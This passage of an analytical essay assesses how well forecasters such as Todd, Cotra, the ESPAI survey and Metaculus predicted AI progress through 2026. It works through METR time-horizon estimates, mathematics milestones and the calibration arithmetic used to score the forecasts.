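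| 7% chance that AI solves a Millennium-type problem (Todd) | End of 2027 | Solved in September 2026 | No |

Only the first two forecasts were due. Both were too low when they could have been too high, so they are fair evidence for Todd, though there are only two. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't.

Other forecasts that have come due give a less one-sided picture. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the AI Digest survey's median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, and it was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026. The two questions may have had different rules about which test results count. At least on this benchmark, "almost everyone" leaves out a sizeable group that got it right.

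Todd's $225 billion is the one forecast he suspects may prove too high, and it doesn't resolve until December. If it covers the same two companies as the superforecasters' $90 billion, his forecast will be closer only if the companies' revenue passes $157.5 billion. Revenue will have passed the superforecasters' figure months before December, but their error may still be smaller than his.

Todd suggests that anyone who took a company leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well, but this could hardly have been refuted yet. Under that rule, a six-month claim from June 2025 would not be late until December 2026, and almost all the claims made during the 18 months he covers were still inside their windows when he wrote. The AI Forecast Ledger marks three company leaders' predictions for 2025 as misses, but Todd's rule is lenient enough to allow a miss of under a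 year.

### Whether large margins settle the matter

Someone defending Todd could correctly reply that selection hardly matters for the forecast of 32%, since the result is 94%. The best score can't fall, so results from November or December can't bring it closer to that forecast.

The reply can also work for a forecaster's whole record. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% range for each number, with a 10% chance that the result finishes above the range. If the number is a best score, it can't fall, so any score that has passed the top of the range by October will also finish above it. The chance of passing the top by October is therefore at most 10%. A scorer can count these misses early without overstating how common they are, as long as she divides by all the forecasts, including the undecided ones.

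Todd reports that the results of two of his five formal forecasts fell outside his ranges, both because he had predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% ranges and the results were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have about an 8% chance of two or more misses in that direction. That is reasonable evidence that he tended to underestimate the pace of progress. The evidence is weaker if the two misses, on mathematics and programming, share a cause. If the forecasts for those two benchmarks always missed together, the chance would be at least 10%.

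Measuring the gaps in percentage points can mislead because, as Todd notes, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Measured in time, Todd puts FrontierMath more than three years ahead of his forecast, and LiveCodeBench Pro was at least one year ahead. The other gaps are smaller, with AI reaching three-hour tasks about eight months before the forecast date and revenue passing $90 billion at least five months early.

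Todd gives the overall tally for his own formal forecasts, so the calculation above is fair to him. But his claim about almost everyone relies on a handful of questions, while LEAP adds new ones every month. Large margins on those few questions can't make up for leaving out the rest. Testing the claim would require every LEAP question with a date in 2025 or 2026, along with the panel's ranges.

### Cotra's revision, ten months early

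Cotra revised her forecast of METR's time horizons before any result had exceeded it. Time horizons measure how hard a task an AI can do by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then fits a curve showing how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, not the time the AI spends working.

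In January 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster recent progress and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. On 5 March Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December.

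Arithmetic supports at least the first half of this. Horizons had been doubling roughly every six months since 2019. Starting from 12 hours in February, they would reach 38 hours after ten more months at that rate, or 68 hours if they doubled every four months. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 5.3 hours, the old rate gives only 17, so the revision depended on the 12-hour estimate being roughly right. Cotra didn't take that number literally and had other evidence. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take people more than eight hours.

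A slow February could equally have led her to lower the forecast, so her method allowed for finding an overestimate too. But she reviewed the forecast because of a surprise, and that kind of review has its own bias.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Taken at face value, these results make the January median of 24 hours look very accurate and the March guess of 100 hours look far too high.

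The two measures use the same definition but different tasks. The old suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so Cotra's median was already beyond what that suite could measure well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones.

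The new tasks may well give lower readings. Extrapolating back from 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 5 to 7 hours for February, depending on when the leading model came out, whereas Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours on the old tasks. If the new suite halves the readings, 27 hours now corresponds to about 54 hours on the old scale, above the top of Cotra's January range. But the old estimate was so imprecise that measurement error could account for most of the difference between the old and new readings.

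Other choices change the numbers by similar amounts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the uncertainty from task selection is often a factor of two in either direction, and finds that other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) finds that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. These estimates come from METR's earlier data and may not carry over to the new tasks. If they do, none alone would raise 27 hours to 100, a factor of 3.7, but two together could.

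Multiplying an AI time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters less when comparing horizons of 12 and 27 hours, since both are above that range.

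The best comparison would run the same models on both suites. METR did this for an earlier change of tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals.

On this evidence, Cotra's January median was probably too low, as she said, but by an uncertain amount. Her guess of more than 100 hours looks too high, because going from 27 hours to 100 takes almost seven months at 3.6 months per doubling. She made the guess conditional on anyone being able to measure the result and doubted that METR could, so it may never be resolved.

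Cotra's next review, published in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), was more complete. It covered all ten of her other concrete predictions for 2026, including the tasks AI had not managed. She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, so she expected five successes. By 13 August AI had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and probably a third, making a simple visual novel. The results were unclear for two more, producing a publishable mathematics paper and organising a child's birthday party. AI had not managed the other five, which included organising a wedding.

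Cotra's probabilities implied five expected successes over the year, or about three with four and a half months left if they were spread evenly. The actual count at that point, between two and five, was roughly in line with this. The count alone can't confirm her impression that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, which relies more on her sense of how close the remaining ones are.

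### One milestone from a survey of many

Todd's most striking example comes from the December 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one such problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

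AI did this about 28 years before the median date, but how surprised the researchers should have been depends on the probability they gave to it happening by now. A median 30 years away implies about 4.5% for the first two years if they thought the chance was the same every year, and less if they thought such problems were out of reach for the time being.

A 4.5% forecast for an event that occurred is a bad miss on its own, but the survey covers many milestones, and this one is in the news because it happened. Judging the survey fairly requires comparing the expected and actual numbers of events across all its milestones, as with the 41 Metaculus date questions.

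Suppose researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave ten milestones a 50% chance each of arriving by the end of 2026, another ten a 20% chance each, and a further 20 a 5% chance each. They should expect 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 of the 40 milestones by then, give or take about two if the milestones are independent. Under the same assumption, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 5% milestones arrives, so well-calibrated researchers should expect a spectacular surprise. The researchers would have greatly underestimated the pace of progress if 16 milestones arrived, and overestimated it if only four did, even if one of the four was proving the Riemann hypothesis.

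ESPAI suits this kind of check because its list of milestones hardly changes between rounds, so nobody could have picked the milestones for having arrived early. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2,778 researchers in that round answered nearly the same questions as those in 2016 and 2022.

Getting the probabilities is harder. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. An analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. None of the three points has to be near 2026. If a respondent's earliest answer is a 10% chance within ten years, a constant yearly chance implies 2.1% within two years, while a curve that rises with the square of the elapsed time implies 0.4%. Over 20 such milestones, the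 expected number of early arrivals would be 0.42 under the first curve, which would make one arrival unremarkable, and 0.08 under the second, which would make it quite surprising.

Published medians allow only a very partial count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the 2023 round gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2047. If the yearly chance is constant, that implies about a 9% chance by the end of 2026. This milestone and the mathematics one add up to 0.135 expected arrivals, and one has arrived. The chance of at least one was about 13%. This tentatively suggests that the researchers' dates were too late, but two milestones from two different rounds are far too few to judge a survey.

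Other forecasters mostly thought an early solution unlikely too. Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa asked in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* whether it would happen before July 2025, and 73 forecasters put the chance at 1%, which was a good forecast. The LEAP experts' 60% by 2040, reported by Murphy and colleagues, implies roughly 7% by the end of 2026 if the chance is the same each year. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. The event therefore counts against nearly everybody and does little to distinguish one group from another.

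These forecasts also differ in what they require. LEAP's question can be met by AI that substantially helps with a solution. Metaculus's *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters have a median of December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. His proof clearly meets LEAP's terms but may never meet Metaculus's.

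### What one bold success says about a forecaster

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". This one prediction may not make Schmidt a reliable guide to what comes next.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Denrell and Fang derive this from a formal model and find consistent results in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts collected by the Wall Street Journal. According to NYU Stern's summary, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this is because people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. When an extreme event happens, they are over-represented among those who predicted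 it.

Suppose a breakthrough happens in one year out of ten. Careful forecasters predict a breakthrough in 30% of the years when one happens and in 2% of the years when one doesn't. Excitable forecasters predict a breakthrough in 90% of the years when one happens and in 50% of the others. Overall, the careful forecasters are right 91% of the time and the excitable ones 54%. But if there are equal numbers of each, three-quarters of the people who correctly predict a breakthrough are excitable. Only one in six of the excitable forecasters' breakthrough predictions comes true, compared with five in eight of the careful forecasters'.

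The conclusion depends on extreme events being rare. If breakthroughs happened every other year, the excitable forecasters would be right 70% of the time and the careful ones 64%. Some people who expect rapid AI progress would say breakthroughs are that frequent now, but one correct forecast can't establish this.

To tell which kind of forecaster Schmidt is, a reader needs to see his other predictions, especially the bold ones that failed. The success still counts in his favour on that question, and Marcus's dismissal counts against Marcus, but neither is much evidence about their dates for AGI.

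### From milestones to human-level AI

Claims that human-level AI would arrive by 2025 failed, and those with later dates remain open. Some of these will be hard to settle even when their dates come. The State of AI Report's "AGI 2027", for example, is undefined, so the report's team has no conditions to check it against. Lee reports that the team held each of its previous ten predictions to all of its stated conditions, and graded two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

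Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so people use benchmark forecasts as a substitute. How strongly benchmark results support a short timeline depends on how much more likely they were if human-level AI is near than if it isn't, and the results themselves don't establish that ratio. Suppose a reader gives a 25% chance to human-level AI by 2035. If she thinks a score of 94% on FrontierMath in 2026 was twice as likely if it arrives by then as if it doesn't, her probability should rise to 40%. If she thinks the score was only 1.2 times as likely, because current training methods work best on hard problems with checkable answers, her probability should rise to 29%.

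The mathematics result suggests that ESPAI's respondents were wrong about the order of events as well as the speed. They put high-level machine intelligence around 2047 in one round and the solution of a Millennium-type problem around 2054 in the next. If AI progress were ahead of schedule on everything, solving such a problem in 2026 would suggest that machines could already do nearly every job, which they can't. An early result in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how far the other dates should move.

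Some forecasters do move their dates in response to such evidence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the change came from measurements, which led them to shorten their estimates of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Another part came from judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. More time-horizon data can show when AI will reach a one-year horizon, but not whether that is enough for an Automated Coder.

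There are good reasons to doubt that benchmark tasks represent ordinary work. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day, because METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and the people it times are new to them. According to Newsroom America, METR tried less tidy work for its November update, and its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

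Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, he finds that models' benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as their horizons on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. The benchmark estimates are shaky. Naam converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's hours, which puts the best models at 26.7 hours with 80% success in September. In November, METR reported about the same length with only 50% success, though on harder tasks. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. But even if the conversion triples the true benchmark horizon, the true horizon would still be more than ten times as long as the one on real work at OpenAI.

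A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, closing it would take about 18 months, so human-level AI could still be near. Naam argues that horizons on real work grow much more slowly, but his evidence is limited to four months of figures from one company (OpenAI, June to October 2026). If he is right, forecasters could be accurate about benchmarks for years and still predict human-level AI far too early.

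Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI reaching her milestones early doesn't necessarily mean she should raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. She chose the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She still thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could come as soon as 2026.
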